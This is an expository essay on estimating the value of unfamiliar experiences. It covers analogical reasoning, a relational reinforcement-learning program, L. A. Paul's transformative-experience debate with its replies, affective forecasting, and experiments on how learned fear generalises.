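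Engineers treat one of their standard analogies in a similar way. Hot gas flowing through a tube loses momentum to the walls through friction, and it also loses heat to them. The *Reynolds analogy* holds that both losses happen by the same mechanism, which gives the equation

f/8 = St

where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. Friction is much easier to measure, so engineers would like to calculate heat transfer from it. They tested the equation by experiment and found that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for turbulent liquids and for smooth flow. No count of similarities between heat and momentum would have told them that.

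On Norton's account, the traveller should look for a fact about herself, such as that she is happy wherever she can spend her evenings outdoors with other people. If this is true of her in general, it directly supports an estimate for the new country, regardless of how similar the two situations are overall. Her stay abroad is just how she learned the fact. If she doubts the estimate, she should look for more evidence about that fact.

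Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formula covers all analogies but argues that Norton's theory works for only a limited class of them. It suits Galileo's case because a single fact plainly covered both the Earth and the moon. But people often use an analogy because they don't yet know whether such a fact exists, so they can't use that fact to judge the analogy. Norton may be right that an inference from one case to the next succeeds only where the facts happen to favour it, but the traveller has to decide before she knows all the facts. She can use Bartha's test in the meantime, though Norton's account explains why an analogy that passes it can still lead her to the wrong conclusion.

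### A learning program that compares relations

Foster and Jones (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Analogical Similarity to Guide Schema Induction and Attention*, built a program that learns values in this way. It stores states it has encountered as *exemplars*, each with a learned value. It estimates a new state's value by averaging the exemplars' values, weighted by their similarity to the new state. This is like the kernel methods described earlier, but its similarity measure depends on relations as well as features.

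The program first looks for the best way to match the parts of the new state with the parts of an exemplar. Foster and Jones illustrate this with a fork in chess, where one piece attacks two others at once. In one position a knight attacks a rook and a king, and in another a queen does. The natural match pairs the knight with the queen, the rook with the rook and the king with the king. In simplified form, the score of a match is

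score = β × (number of matching objects) + Σ (1 + number of matching roles)

The sum covers each pair of matched relations, and β (beta) sets how much the objects count. A role, attacker or attacked, matches when the pieces that fill it in the two relations are paired with each other. With β = 1, the rook and king add 2 to the score. Each of the two attacks adds 1 for the relation and 2 for its roles, so the total is 8. A match that paired the knight with the rook and the rook with the queen could score no more than 4. The score gives some weight to surface features, but more to the shared pattern of attack.

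The program then turns the best score into a similarity:

sim = e^(θ × best score)

where θ (theta) sets how sharply similarity rises with the score. The exemplar's weight in the average is this similarity multiplied by its *attention*, a number that grows if the exemplar has predicted better than the program's overall estimate and shrinks if it has predicted worse. After each move, the program calculates its prediction error in the usual way and corrects the values of the exemplars in proportion to how much each contributed.

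The program also forms general concepts, called *schemas*. When an exemplar has reduced the prediction error by an unusually large amount, the program makes a schema from only what that exemplar and the current state have in common. From two forks, it could keep "one piece attacks two others" and drop the knight and the queen. It stores the schema with the exemplars and learns a separate value for it, which it can apply to the next fork immediately.

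Foster and Jones tested the program on noughts and crosses. They described each position by the contents of its nine squares and by the eight lines of three squares on which a player can win. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The finished game then moved to a *terminal state*, after which the learner receives no further reward and learns nothing more. They fixed the value of this state at zero.

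The researchers compared five versions of the program. The simplest compared positions square by square. It counted a cross in the top left corner and a cross in the top right, with the rest of the board empty, as alike in only seven squares out of nine. The relational version could rotate or reflect the board first, so it treated the two positions as identical. The remaining versions added schemas formed at random, schemas formed from useful comparisons, and finally learned attention. Each version played 50,000 training games against copies of itself, and they averaged the results of 64 independent runs. In regular tests against a perfect opponent, a version scored a point for every move after which it could still force a draw.

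The square-by-square version learned extremely slowly, and the relational version did better. Schemas chosen for their usefulness helped, and learned attention helped further. The same number of random schemas brought no improvement. The comparison between chosen and random schemas is the most informative part of the experiment, because it suggests that finding shared structure is useful only when the structure helps to predict the outcome.

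The researchers gave the program a lot of help, though. Rotating or reflecting a noughts-and-crosses board never changes the value of a position, so the similarity measure they built in was certain to be right. They also told the program which lines of squares to treat as related. It then learned from tens of thousands of games which patterns on those lines were good or bad. Foster and Jones present the results as showing that the idea can work, but they don't claim that people learn the game this way. The traveller has to choose her own list of relations, and she can't correct it through repeated trials.

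### Surface likeness as evidence of shared causes

Taken further, the stricter view suggests dropping analogy and tracing causes instead. A pocket calculator adds because of how its transistors connect. An engineer can prove that it will add correctly without mentioning an abacus, and she can look for the fault if it gets a sum wrong. Someone who expected a machine to add because it had rows of beads, like an abacus, would have no faulty step to find when it failed, because the mistake would be the expectation that beads would make it add.

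Critics of artificial neural networks once argued in much the same way. They said that building a machine from many connected units, like a brain, gives no reason to expect it to be intelligent. Large neural networks have since learned to converse and write computer programs. Their success suggests that the resemblance to brains deserved more weight than the critics gave it. It doesn't prove that the resemblance was the reason they succeeded, since engineers also changed the designs and trained the networks on vast amounts of data.

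A common reply to the stricter view is that things which look alike often have similar causes. Suppose that one in five of the situations the traveller might compare with her stay shares the causes that matter. If 80 per cent of those resemble the stay on the surface, and 30 per cent of the others do, then a situation that resembles the stay has a 40 per cent chance of sharing those causes, up from 20 per cent. If 80 per cent of the others resembled it as well, the chance would stay at 20 per cent. Surface similarity is therefore weaker evidence of shared causes the more often it misleads in situations of that kind.

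Some people defend likeness by appealing to simplicity. If two things share one property, the simplest guess is that they share the rest. Suppose ten other properties are unknown, so there are 1,024 possible combinations of matches and mismatches, and a complete match is 100 times as probable as any other single combination. The complete match is then the best single guess, but its probability is only about 9 per cent because there are so many alternatives. The chance that any particular property matches is about 54 per cent, slightly better than even, so in this example simplicity gives likeness only a little weight.

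Likeness can also be used to select memories, and structure to compare them with the new situation. Comparing every memory relation by relation would take far too long. Foster and Jones suggest that a fuller version of their program could first use a quick comparison of features to pick out promising memories and then compare only those in detail. The traveller probably thinks of her three months abroad because of the streets and the weather. She can then ask what made those months enjoyable.

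### How experts recognise relevant likeness

A similarity that looks superficial to one person may be structural to someone who knows the field better. A lawyer, for example, may immediately see a resemblance between a contaminated bottle of ginger beer and a car with a hidden defect that few other people would notice, because the buyer can't inspect the inside of either. In the 1932 British case *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a woman became ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a dead snail. The House of Lords held the manufacturer responsible, partly because she had no chance to inspect the drink beforehand. Courts later applied the principle to a lift that collapsed after careless repairs, but not to a faulty crane that injured a workman who had been able to examine it and knew about its defects.

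Sceptics such as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argue that the analogy adds nothing here. A judge needs some rule to determine that the chance of inspection is relevant and the snail is not, and once she has that rule she can apply it directly. Defenders of legal analogy accept that a principle must underlie the comparison, but they deny that the lawyer has to think of it. Psychological research suggests that people often reason directly from one case to another, guided by principles they have absorbed through training, much as a chess master sees a good move without reciting the reasons for it.

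This ability seems to stay within a field. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found in 1988 that legal training had no significant effect on students' verbal reasoning, in tests that included analogies. In some fields, experts may even use analogies less than beginners do, because they know enough theory to apply it directly. They also know which features have mattered in many earlier cases.

The traveller could therefore learn more from someone who has helped hundreds of people to emigrate than from someone who is merely good at spotting analogies. An adviser with that experience might notice at once that she has never had to make friends abroad without a plan to return home. But this kind of judgement depends on having seen how earlier cases turned out, so nobody can acquire it for a state whose outcome no one has been able to observe.

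### When the causes are unknown

The surest way to transfer a value would be to know everything that determines it. Davies and Russell call such knowledge a *determination rule*. Suppose a used car's value to a particular buyer depends only on its make, year, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Two cars that match on all six must then have the same value to her. If she knows the value of one, she can infer the value of the other without knowing how much each factor counts, as long as nothing is missing from the list.

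People seldom know all the relevant relations and causes for a state they have never been in. Medical researchers test drugs on animals partly because they don't know everything that might affect the result. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and later tests showed that it did. Its chemical structure also resembled morphine's, but he didn't fully know the causes. If he had needed to know them all before making any estimate, he would have had no reason to test the drug as a painkiller.

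One successful guess shows that an incomplete list can still be useful, but not that such guesses are generally reliable. They can fail, as with the supposed seas on the moon. The stricter view works best when the place is new but the causes are familiar. Galileo never went to the moon, but he understood light well enough to estimate the height of its mountains.

It works less well when the target has important causes that the source did not. The traveller's check of her three months abroad gave a value of 34, but it covered only the things that had made the stay enjoyable. Suppose looking for work would make her life there worse by 5 a month for six months. After discounting, that lowers the value to about 11. If missing her friends also made it worse by 2 a month indefinitely, the value would fall to about −9, and she would be better off at home. Her table included neither problem because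 neither had been part of the stay.

She can fill some of these gaps from other sources. She may have looked for work at home, and she can ask people who have already emigrated how much they miss their friends. For a state that nobody can describe from experience, she would have no one to ask, and she might not know which causes were missing from her list. The view, applied strictly, would then give her no estimate.

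She would still have to choose. If she stays at home because she can't estimate the value of emigrating, she acts as if it were below 0, the value she gave to ordinary life. She would have no more evidence for that than for the arbitrary starting entry in a table of values.

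## The view that some experiences cannot be valued in advance

The traveller could work out which parts of her stay abroad would last if she emigrated because she had lived through them. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that for some experiences a newcomer has no comparable experience to judge from. Her main example is having a first child. She claims that a childless person can't rationally decide whether to have a child based on what she thinks it would be like.

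### Paul's argument

Paul, a philosopher, starts from a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every scientific fact about colour and eyesight. When she walks out and sees something red, she still learns what it is like to see red. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person can find out what it is like only by having it. A first taste of Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, is a minor example.

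An experience is *personally transformative* if it radically changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite rarely does this, but having a first child often does. A *transformative experience* in Paul's full sense is both epistemically and personally transformative.

For parenthood, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who decides in the usual way whether to have a child bases her choice on what having one would be like for her.
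2. She can't know what it would be like until she has one.
3. If she doesn't know what an experience would be like, she can't rationally give it a value.
4. If she can't give a value to one of the outcomes, she can't rationally choose between them.
5. Therefore she can't rationally decide in the usual way, whichever option she picks.

Mary's case is meant to support the inference that someone who doesn't know what an experience is like can't value it. Before she leaves the room, she can't tell whether seeing red will delight or terrify her. Even if she knew it would frighten her, she wouldn't know how intense the fear would be. She also doesn't know which beliefs and desires the experience would give her. She therefore lacks both terms of the equation that splits value into a present reward and the value of what follows.

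Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know how likely the outcomes are. Suppose a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can have a plain steak, worth 4 if it is poor and 6 if it is good, or an unusual seafood dish, worth −5 or 9. The *maximin* rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome has the highest value, here the steak, and the *maximax* rule is to choose the option whose best outcome has the highest value, here the seafood. Both rules use the four values but no probabilities, and the diner can supply the values because she has eaten good and bad meals of both kinds.

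A visitor to Australia who has never tasted anything like Vegemite has no such values. Paul argues that labelling the possible outcomes "delicious" and "disgusting" wouldn't supply them, because she still wouldn't know how delicious or how disgusting the taste would be. If she guessed accurately, it would be by luck.

Paul's conclusion applies only to people who choose by what the experience would be like. A couple who need an heir or more workers on the farm can decide whether to have a child based on that need, and a tourist can rationally try Vegemite if paid enough. But Paul thinks that what it is like to have a first child could be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else.

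### Averaging over one's own possible tastes

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew treats uncertainty about one's own utilities like any other uncertainty about the world. He imagines a coin toss in which he wins a piece of toast with Vegemite, which he has never tried, if the coin lands heads, and loses £1 if it lands tails. He doesn't know the utility of the toast, so he divides the heads outcome into several possibilities, one for each utility the toast might have for him.

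Suppose there are only two, 3 if he likes it and −4 if he doesn't, and that losing the pound is worth −1. If he thinks he has a 70 per cent chance of liking it, the bet is worth

½ × [0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−4)] + ½ × (−1) = −0.05

Refusing the bet is worth 0 and accepting it is worth less, so he should refuse. If he had an 80 per cent chance of liking the toast, the bet would be worth 0.3 and he should accept. He can decide without imagining the taste because he needs only the probabilities, which he can improve by asking people who have eaten the toast.

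The same method works for parenthood if the evidence is good enough. In Pettigrew's example, 70 per cent of a large random sample assign a high utility to being a parent and 30 per cent assign a low one. A childless member of the same population who has no other evidence could be 70 per cent confident that being a parent would have a high utility for her. If high means 50, low means −40 and staying childless means 0, having a child has an expected utility of 23.

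That figure is sensitive to extreme outcomes. If there were also a 1 per cent chance of an outcome worth −3,000, the expected utility would fall to about −7. Paul doubts that a prospective parent can reasonably narrow the range of possible utilities. This seems too pessimistic, given that billions of people have become parents. But someone still has to turn "high" and "low" into numbers, and a survey may miss the rare disasters.

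Paul's main objection, which she argues in a passage from her 2014 book that Pettigrew quotes, is that people want to choose "in a way that is true to ourselves". She suggests that someone who relies on statistics about other people is like someone who obeys a moral code or a group without sharing its values.

Pettigrew answers by changing a detail of the survey example. Suppose the prospective parent learns that everyone surveyed has wildly different tastes from hers in every other part of life. She would then abandon her 70 per cent estimate, whereas someone merely deferring to the majority would have no reason to. Pettigrew concludes that she consults other people to find out about herself. This seems right, and it also shows how much her estimate depends on whether she resembles the people surveyed in the ways that matter.

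### Testimony, behaviour and partly similar experiences

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that a person can value an experience before she knows what it is like. Most people don't know what a year in solitary confinement is like, but they can be confident that they would hate it.

They also point out that Paul's argument would apply to many decisions. Someone who accepts a first date has a small chance of becoming a parent as a result. If she can't assign a value to parenthood, she can't calculate the expected utility of the date either. Nearly every choice might lead to some new experience, so if Paul is right, decision theory would be almost useless.

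Testimony is one way to learn the value of an experience. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives customers an experience they have almost certainly never had. Thousands of people have tried it, all say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has excellent reason to go in, even though she has no idea what happens inside. If half of the people who eat durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, she should think she is equally likely to have either reaction. Whether she should try the fruit then depends on how much she minds the risk.

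Paul accepted in correspondence with Dougherty and colleagues that a person can rationally rely on testimony in these two cases. But she argued that people differ widely in how they value many transformative experiences. Dougherty and colleagues agree that this makes testimony harder to use, but they deny that the novelty of the experience is the reason. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, even though everyone knows what toothpaste is like.

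The evidence about parenthood and well-being is mixed. Paul cites research in which parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average than people without children. In one analysis of survey data, no group of parents reported higher emotional well-being than non-parents. In another study, fathers were more satisfied with life but mothers were not.

Paul imagines Sally, who has always expected a child to make her happy but decides against having one because of such findings. Paul finds this bizarre, since Sally seems to be ignoring her own preferences. Dougherty and colleagues argue that Sally has simply changed her mind about whether a child would satisfy those preferences.

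They are right that Sally can learn about herself from other people, but these surveys are weak evidence for her decision. The surveys compare parents with people who have no children, and those who chose to have children may have differed from the others to begin with. Sally needs to compare her own life with a child to her life without one, and nobody can observe both.

Behaviour is another source of evidence. A dog that bounds along a beach with its tail wagging is clearly enjoying itself, although no human knows what it is like to be a dog. A lifelong teetotaller can tell that a laughing drunk is having a good time, and that a severely depressed person who has stopped eating and seeing friends is not. But behaviour is usually clearer evidence of whether an experience is good or bad than of how good or bad it is.

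The remaining source of evidence Dougherty and colleagues describe is similar experience. If Mary reads that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, she can compare it with soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies. If she found all of those revolting, she will probably dislike Vegemite. They argue that a childless nursery teacher who loves looking after children can likewise make some estimate of how he would value being a parent.

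Paul had already rejected this comparison. She argues that looking after other people's children doesn't involve the hormonal changes of pregnancy and birth, or the experience of seeing and holding one's own newborn. In terms of Gaussian process regression, she is claiming that parenthood is so far from anything a childless person has experienced that his estimate returns to its default. Teaching may also share too few of the relevant causes with parenthood, since part of what the teacher enjoys may be handing the children back at the end of the day. But he does know how he reacts to tantrums, repetition and small children's jokes, and it would be odd if none of those reactions affected how he found parenthood.

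### Knowing what something is like by degrees

*Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* (Cath, 2022) distinguishes three grades of knowing what an experience is like. Someone who has fought in a war has gold knowledge of what it is like. An ambulance officer has silver knowledge if she has treated people in shock with terrible injuries and recognises her own experiences in a soldier's memoir. Someone who has only read soldiers' accounts has bronze knowledge.

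Cath uses these grades to argue that Paul's argument may depend on two meanings of "know". Only a parent can have gold knowledge of being a parent, but anyone who has read about it or had similar experiences can have bronze or silver knowledge. Paul's claim that a childless person can't know what parenthood is like is true only of gold knowledge. Her conclusion follows only if even a rough estimate of parenthood's value requires gold knowledge, which the case of Mary does not establish.

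Cath supports the objection with an example that Paul should accept. Stephanie has often been on holiday to the Isle of Skye and is deciding whether to go again or stay at home. Paul thinks she can value the trip by imagining it. But imagination reproduces experience poorly, as anyone can check by picturing a friend's face and then looking at it. If Stephanie's imperfect picture is good enough for a rough value, an imperfect picture built from similar experiences could be too.

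The comparison shows that such an estimate is possible in principle, but not how often it is any good. Stephanie probably misses some details when she imagines Skye, while the nursery teacher may miss the feature of parenthood that matters most. Cath accepts that Paul's view works well when a person lacks all or nearly all of a sense. Mary has seen nothing that could help her imagine red, and a blind musician considering an operation to gain sight would be in the same position.

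The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued that childless people can have partial knowledge of parenthood, describing what she had learned from looking after her younger sister and a friend's child. Paul suggested that these experiences sounded like types of parenting, so Harman's knowledge was consistent with Paul's view. Cath responds that other related experiences could be informative without being parenting. Also, if more experiences count as parenting, fewer people have no experience of it to draw on.

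### Value that does not depend on the feeling

In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen questions whether people should decide mainly by what an outcome would feel like. He thinks achievement, friendship and a meaningful life are good for people in themselves, and usually matter more than the quality of their experiences. The painter Gauguin couldn't know what it would be like to leave his family and move to Tahiti. But he could know that becoming a great artist would be better for him than remaining a mediocre one, and he could estimate which choice made greatness more likely.

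Kauppinen also thinks Paul asks for more detail about experience than a person needs. On his view, an experience is good or bad in itself only through its contribution to happiness. He has little idea what durian tastes like, but he knows that eating it won't be as horrible as having a tooth pulled or as enjoyable as winning a Nobel Prize. That range may be narrow enough for him to make a decision.

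Whether knowing the range of possible feelings is enough to settle a choice depends on the other values at stake. Suppose that, leaving feelings aside, having a child is 30 points better than staying childless. If the difference in feelings must lie between −10 and 10 points, having a child is the better choice whatever the feelings turn out to be. If it could lie anywhere between −100 and 100, the feelings could easily make staying childless the better choice.

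Paul's own solution is to choose by what she calls *revelatory value*, the value of discovering what the experience is like and who one will become. In Kauppinen's illustration, finding out what it is like to be a parent might be worth 10, and never finding out what it is like to remain childless might be worth −5, for a net gain of 5. But the experience of being a parent might be worth anything from −100 to 100, and nobody should accept that risk for a discovery worth 5. A person who stays childless also discovers what it is like to grow old without children. Kauppinen adds that Paul told him she doesn't fully endorse the claim that revelatory value is enough to justify such choices.

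Reuter and Messerli (2018) asked people to rate how much six considerations would matter in deciding whether to have a child. What parenthood would feel like came fourth, so they concluded that it was less important than Paul had assumed. In *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021) repeated the survey with 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40 and found the same order. What parenthood would feel like scored 8.0 out of 10, behind discussion with a partner (9.3), cost (9.0) and fit with life goals (8.7).

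Chituc and colleagues suggest that people give less weight to what they find hard to judge, even if they care about it. A novice buying a diamond may go by its size because he can't assess its clarity. To test this, they asked the same participants to imagine visiting a possible future, spending 24 hours there with their own child, and returning with vivid memories. Of the 100, 76 would take the trip, and 91 per cent of those would pay for it. The median price among those willing to go was 150 dollars. The trip appealed to 96 per cent of those who leaned towards having children but were unsure, and to 47 per cent of those certain they didn't want any.

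These payments were imaginary, and some people offered implausibly large sums, up to 10 million dollars. The answers still suggest that people want to know what parenthood would feel like, which is evidence that the feeling matters to them. But many participants also thought the trip would help them make a better decision. A single day is a small and possibly untypical sample of being a parent, so they were treating partial knowledge as useful, much as Cath does.

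### How well people predict their own feelings

Paul contrasts new experiences with familiar ones, which people can supposedly value by imagining them. Research on *affective forecasting*, the prediction of one's own future feelings, makes that contrast less sharp. Kauppinen summarises a 2003 review by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who found that people are poor judges of how strongly and for how long they will react to events. Most often, people overestimate the emotional effect of an event, an error called *impact bias*.

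People usually take much less time than they expect to adjust to failing to get a job, breaking up with a partner or being refused a permanent university post. They make the same mistake about losing a limb or having a child with Down's syndrome. In most cases, their mood returns to its usual level or close to it. Those who care for a severely disabled child without help from family or neighbours often don't adjust, but their difficulty is predictable.

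The gap between what healthy people expect from a disability and what disabled people report could have several causes. Someone imagining the loss of a leg may think only about walking and forget that most of her day would still consist of meals, work and conversation. Someone who has lost a leg may have come to want different things, or she may use the rating scale differently, so that she now gives a 7 out of 10 to a mood she would once have given a 5. Only the first explanation implies that the healthy person was simply mistaken about how she would feel.

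Wilson and Gilbert list poor recall of past experiences among the causes, and it is a problem for every method that estimates a new state's value from remembered ones. Suppose a commuter has made ten train journeys. Nine were worth 5 each and one, with a long breakdown, was worth −20, so the average is 2.5. If only the breakdown comes to mind, she will forecast −20 for the next journey, however well she judges how similar the journeys are.

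Cath also mentions a meta-analysis in which Mathony and Messerli found that people predicted their happiness inaccurately, but no worse for transformative experiences than for others. Paul could reply that predicting how happy an event will make someone is different from imagining what it will be like. If the finding holds, though, a prospective parent is no worse at predicting her happiness than someone facing a more ordinary change, and both should probably rely less on imagination.

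### Asking someone who has been there

Another person's report can be a better guide than one's own imagination. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested this with speed dates. Female undergraduates predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a male student. According to *Time*, some first saw the man's photograph and a profile that included his age, height, home town and favourite film, while the others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100.

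The women who saw only the other woman's rating made more accurate predictions. The researchers then found the same thing when 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by their peers. In both experiments, participants and independent judges wrongly expected information about the event itself to be more useful.

The samples were small. Time reports 33 women in the first experiment and the paper's abstract reports 25, perhaps because some women only supplied ratings for others to use. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) applies the result to holidays and claims that asking a stranger who has just been on a cruise makes an accurate prediction 30 to 60 per cent more likely. But the experiments didn't test cruises, which last much longer than speed dates.

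A simple calculation shows when a stranger's report should help. Suppose people's enjoyment of an event varies around an average with standard deviation σ (sigma), and one person's deviation from the average tells us nothing about another's. If someone uses the average of n reports as her forecast, her typical error is

σ × √(1 + 1/n)

Suppose also that her own forecasts are typically wrong by 20 points.

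| How much people differ (σ) | Error using one report | Error using ten reports | Error using her own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 30 | 42.4 | 31.5 | 20 |

Even one report is more accurate than her own forecast when people react alike. If their reactions differ widely, even ten reports are less accurate than her forecast, and no number of reports from people in general would bring the error below 30. The students in the speed-dating experiment presumably agreed fairly well about who was good company.

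Paul's point that people vary widely in how they value parenthood is therefore serious. A prospective parent could reduce the variation by asking people who resemble her, but she would have to know which resemblances matter, and Paul thinks psychologists are only beginning to find out. No one can report on some other states, such as being dead.

### When the experience changes what a person wants

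Even if all these difficulties disappeared and a person could predict exactly how she would feel, she might still not know how to choose, because the experience could change what she wants. Paul illustrates this in her book with a choice about becoming a vampire. A neighbour who was a vegetarian and practised Buddhism became a vampire against her will, and now she loves it. Her report may be a perfectly accurate guide to how happy a new vampire will be, but it reflects a vampire's preferences rather than those of the human who is deciding.

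Dougherty and colleagues accept that this is a real problem. Standard decision theory starts from a person's current preferences and has no rule for weighting preferences she doesn't yet have. They argue that the problem is unrelated to ignorance of what an experience is like, since preferences can also shift when the experience is familiar. If they are right, the most persistent difficulty in Paul's examples comes from personal transformation and doesn't depend on her original argument about unknown feelings.

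Pettigrew proposes that a person should take a weighted sum of the values she would hold at different times. Suppose someone who now prefers time with friends to time with family is deciding whether to adopt a child. She currently gives adopting a value of 3 and not adopting a value of 7. If she adopts, she will come to prefer family life and give adopting a value of 9. If she doesn't, her values will stay the same. With weight w on her later values and 1 − w on her present ones, the totals are

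adopting: (1 − w) × 3 + w × 9 = 3 + 6w

not adopting: (1 − w) × 7 + w × 7 = 7

Adopting scores higher than not adopting only if w is greater than two thirds. With equal weights, adopting scores 6, so she should not adopt, even though she would be glad afterwards if she did.

Pettigrew doesn't claim to know what the weights should be. One option is to give less weight to later values the more they differ from present ones, so a left-wing voter could largely ignore the views of the right-wing pensioner she may become. But the same rule would favour a woman staying childless simply because parents' values differ from hers, which seems narrow-minded if those values are just as reasonable. She could ask which values she would like to have, but that preference may change too. For example, she now approves of putting friends first, but as a parent she would approve of putting family first.

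The numbers also have to be on a common scale, and a parent's rating of 9 may not measure the same thing as a childless person's 7. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, choosing for a future self resembles dividing resources among people, because both require comparing values across minds that have no access to each other.

The equation for value at the start of this report leaves out this issue because it assigns each state a single reward, however much the learner has changed by the time she reaches it. For the person deciding whether to adopt, the reward depends on whether it is judged by her present or her later preferences. Better forecasts or more reports from parents could make her more confident about the 9, but she could not use them to determine what w should be.

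## What people transfer in experiments: likeness or an inferred rule

Someone bitten by a dog may fear the next dog she meets for several reasons. She may mistake it for the same dog. She may see that it is a different dog but expect dogs that look alike to behave alike. Or she may have concluded that bigger dogs are more dangerous, in which case a much bigger dog will frighten her more than one that looks like the dog that bit her.

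If the next dog is only slightly bigger, she will probably be wary of it whatever her reason. But the reasons lead to very different estimates for an enormous dog, so researchers studying how people value unfamiliar things have to tell the reasons apart.

### Fear of shapes that never caused harm

In *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, Verra, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) told 140 adults online that they were on a space mission to learn about a species of dangerous screaming flower. The flowers were simple drawings of nine shapes, ranging from round to spiky. During training, participants saw only the middle shape, followed by a recorded scream through their headphones on 25, 50 or 75 per cent of trials. They then saw all nine shapes, four times each, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely each was to scream. They received no feedback on these ratings,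 so they never learned whether the other eight shapes were dangerous.

Before training, the researchers measured how well each person could tell similar shapes apart. They then set the steps between neighbouring shapes so that the person would notice the difference either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Every participant went through six conditions, one for each combination of three scream rates and two step sizes, and each condition used flowers of a different colour.

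The researchers compared two models of the ratings. In the *perceptual model*, people fear a new shape only when they mistake it for the trained one, which happens less often the more the two differ. Suppose someone expects the trained flower to scream half the time and mistakes its neighbour for it three times in ten. She rates the neighbour 50 those times and 0 otherwise. Her ratings average 15, which looks like mild fear, although she never gives a rating near 15.

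In the *value model*, people see each shape correctly and work out its rating from that of the trained shape:

rating = a + V × G(d)

Here V is how likely the person thinks the trained shape is to scream, d is the distance from that shape, and a is a constant that raises or lowers all her ratings. G can take two forms. The bell-shaped form is

G(d) = 2 / (1 + e^(d²/λ))

This equals 1 at the trained shape and falls towards 0 on both sides, more slowly if λ is larger. The other form is *monotonic*, meaning that it only rises or only falls along the line. On one side of the trained shape it falls just as the bell-shaped form does, and on the other side it rises by the same amounts. The table shows both forms for someone who thinks spikier flowers are worse, with V = 50, λ = 4 and a = 0.

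| Shape | Bell-shaped rating | Monotonic rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps rounder | 2 | 2 |
| 2 steps rounder | 27 | 27 |
| Trained shape | 50 | 50 |
| 2 steps spikier | 27 | 73 |
| 4 steps spikier | 2 | 98 |

The researchers fitted 840 curves, one for each of 140 people in each of six conditions. The value model was the best fit for about 85 per cent of them, and about 63 per cent of those were monotonic. In just over half of all the curves, then, people expected a shape at one end of the line, which they had never heard scream, to be worse than the only shape they had heard scream. Three quarters of participants showed the same pattern in all six conditions. When the researchers asked afterwards whether participants had worried about a flower even more dangerous than the one that screamed, 76 per cent of those with mostly monotonic curves said yes, compared with 21 per cent of the others.

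Likeness to the trained shape can't explain a monotonic curve, because it would make ratings peak at that shape. These participants seem to have assumed that danger increases with spikiness, or with roundness. They had no evidence for this, since they had learned about only one shape, in the middle of the range. Gaussian process regression could reproduce their ratings with a linear kernel, but a learner who chooses that kernel has already made the same assumption.

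The perceptual model fitted the remaining 15 per cent of curves best. In these, individual ratings did tend to bunch at 0 and at the rating for the trained shape, as they should if people sometimes mistook a new shape for the trained one. Such confusion could explain the monotonic curves only if people had misremembered which shape was paired with the scream and thought it was an extreme one. Other researchers have found such memory errors. Verra and colleagues saw no systematic error here, but their design couldn't separate ordinary forgetting from difficulty telling the shapes apart. They also asked people directly how likely a scream was, which may have encouraged people to reason about it.

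Even people who transferred value were sensitive to how alike the shapes looked. They spread that value over more steps when the steps were harder to see. A higher scream rate also widened the spread, but only in the monotonic curves.

### Anxiety and overgeneralised fear

People with anxiety disorders often fear many things that resemble a past threat, which psychologists call *overgeneralisation*. This could happen because they confuse safe things with dangerous ones, or because they expect too much harm from things they can tell apart.

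Verra and colleagues measured participants' *trait anxiety*, their general tendency to be anxious, with a questionnaire. More anxious participants gave slightly higher ratings, especially to the shapes furthest from the trained one. They were not significantly worse at telling shapes apart, and the value model's advantage over the perceptual model in fitting ratings was slightly larger for them than for less anxious participants. These results suggest that more anxious participants expected too much harm.

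The effect was very small, however. The correlations were about 0.1, so anxiety accounted for roughly 1 per cent of the variation. On its own, anxiety had no significant effect on λ, and it did not predict whether a person's curve was bell-shaped or monotonic. The researchers had not preregistered the study (published their planned analyses before collecting the data), and a result this weak could depend on which analyses they chose. They also had little control over the conditions in which people took part online. None of the participants had a current diagnosis of mental illness, so the result may not apply to patients.

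It is also hard to say how much generalisation of fear is too much. Suppose someone loses 1 unit of value by avoiding a dog and would lose 50 if it bit her. She is better off avoiding any dog with more than a 2 per cent chance of biting her, so she can sensibly keep away from a dog she thinks is almost certainly harmless. She overgeneralises if she thinks a dog has a 30 per cent chance of biting her when the real chance is one in a thousand.

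### Strong responses without a rule

People can respond most strongly to something they have never experienced, even without inferring a rule. Kahnt and Tobler (2016), in *Dopamine regulates stimulus generalization in the human hippocampus*, trained people with two striped patches. One, tilted at 39 degrees, paid 20 cents half the time, and the other, tilted at 51 degrees, never paid. The researchers swapped the two tilts for some participants. The next day, participants saw 15 other tilts, without feedback, and said whether each was the rewarded patch, the unrewarded patch or neither. They answered "rewarded" most often for a tilt slightly farther from the unrewarded one than the rewarded tilt was.

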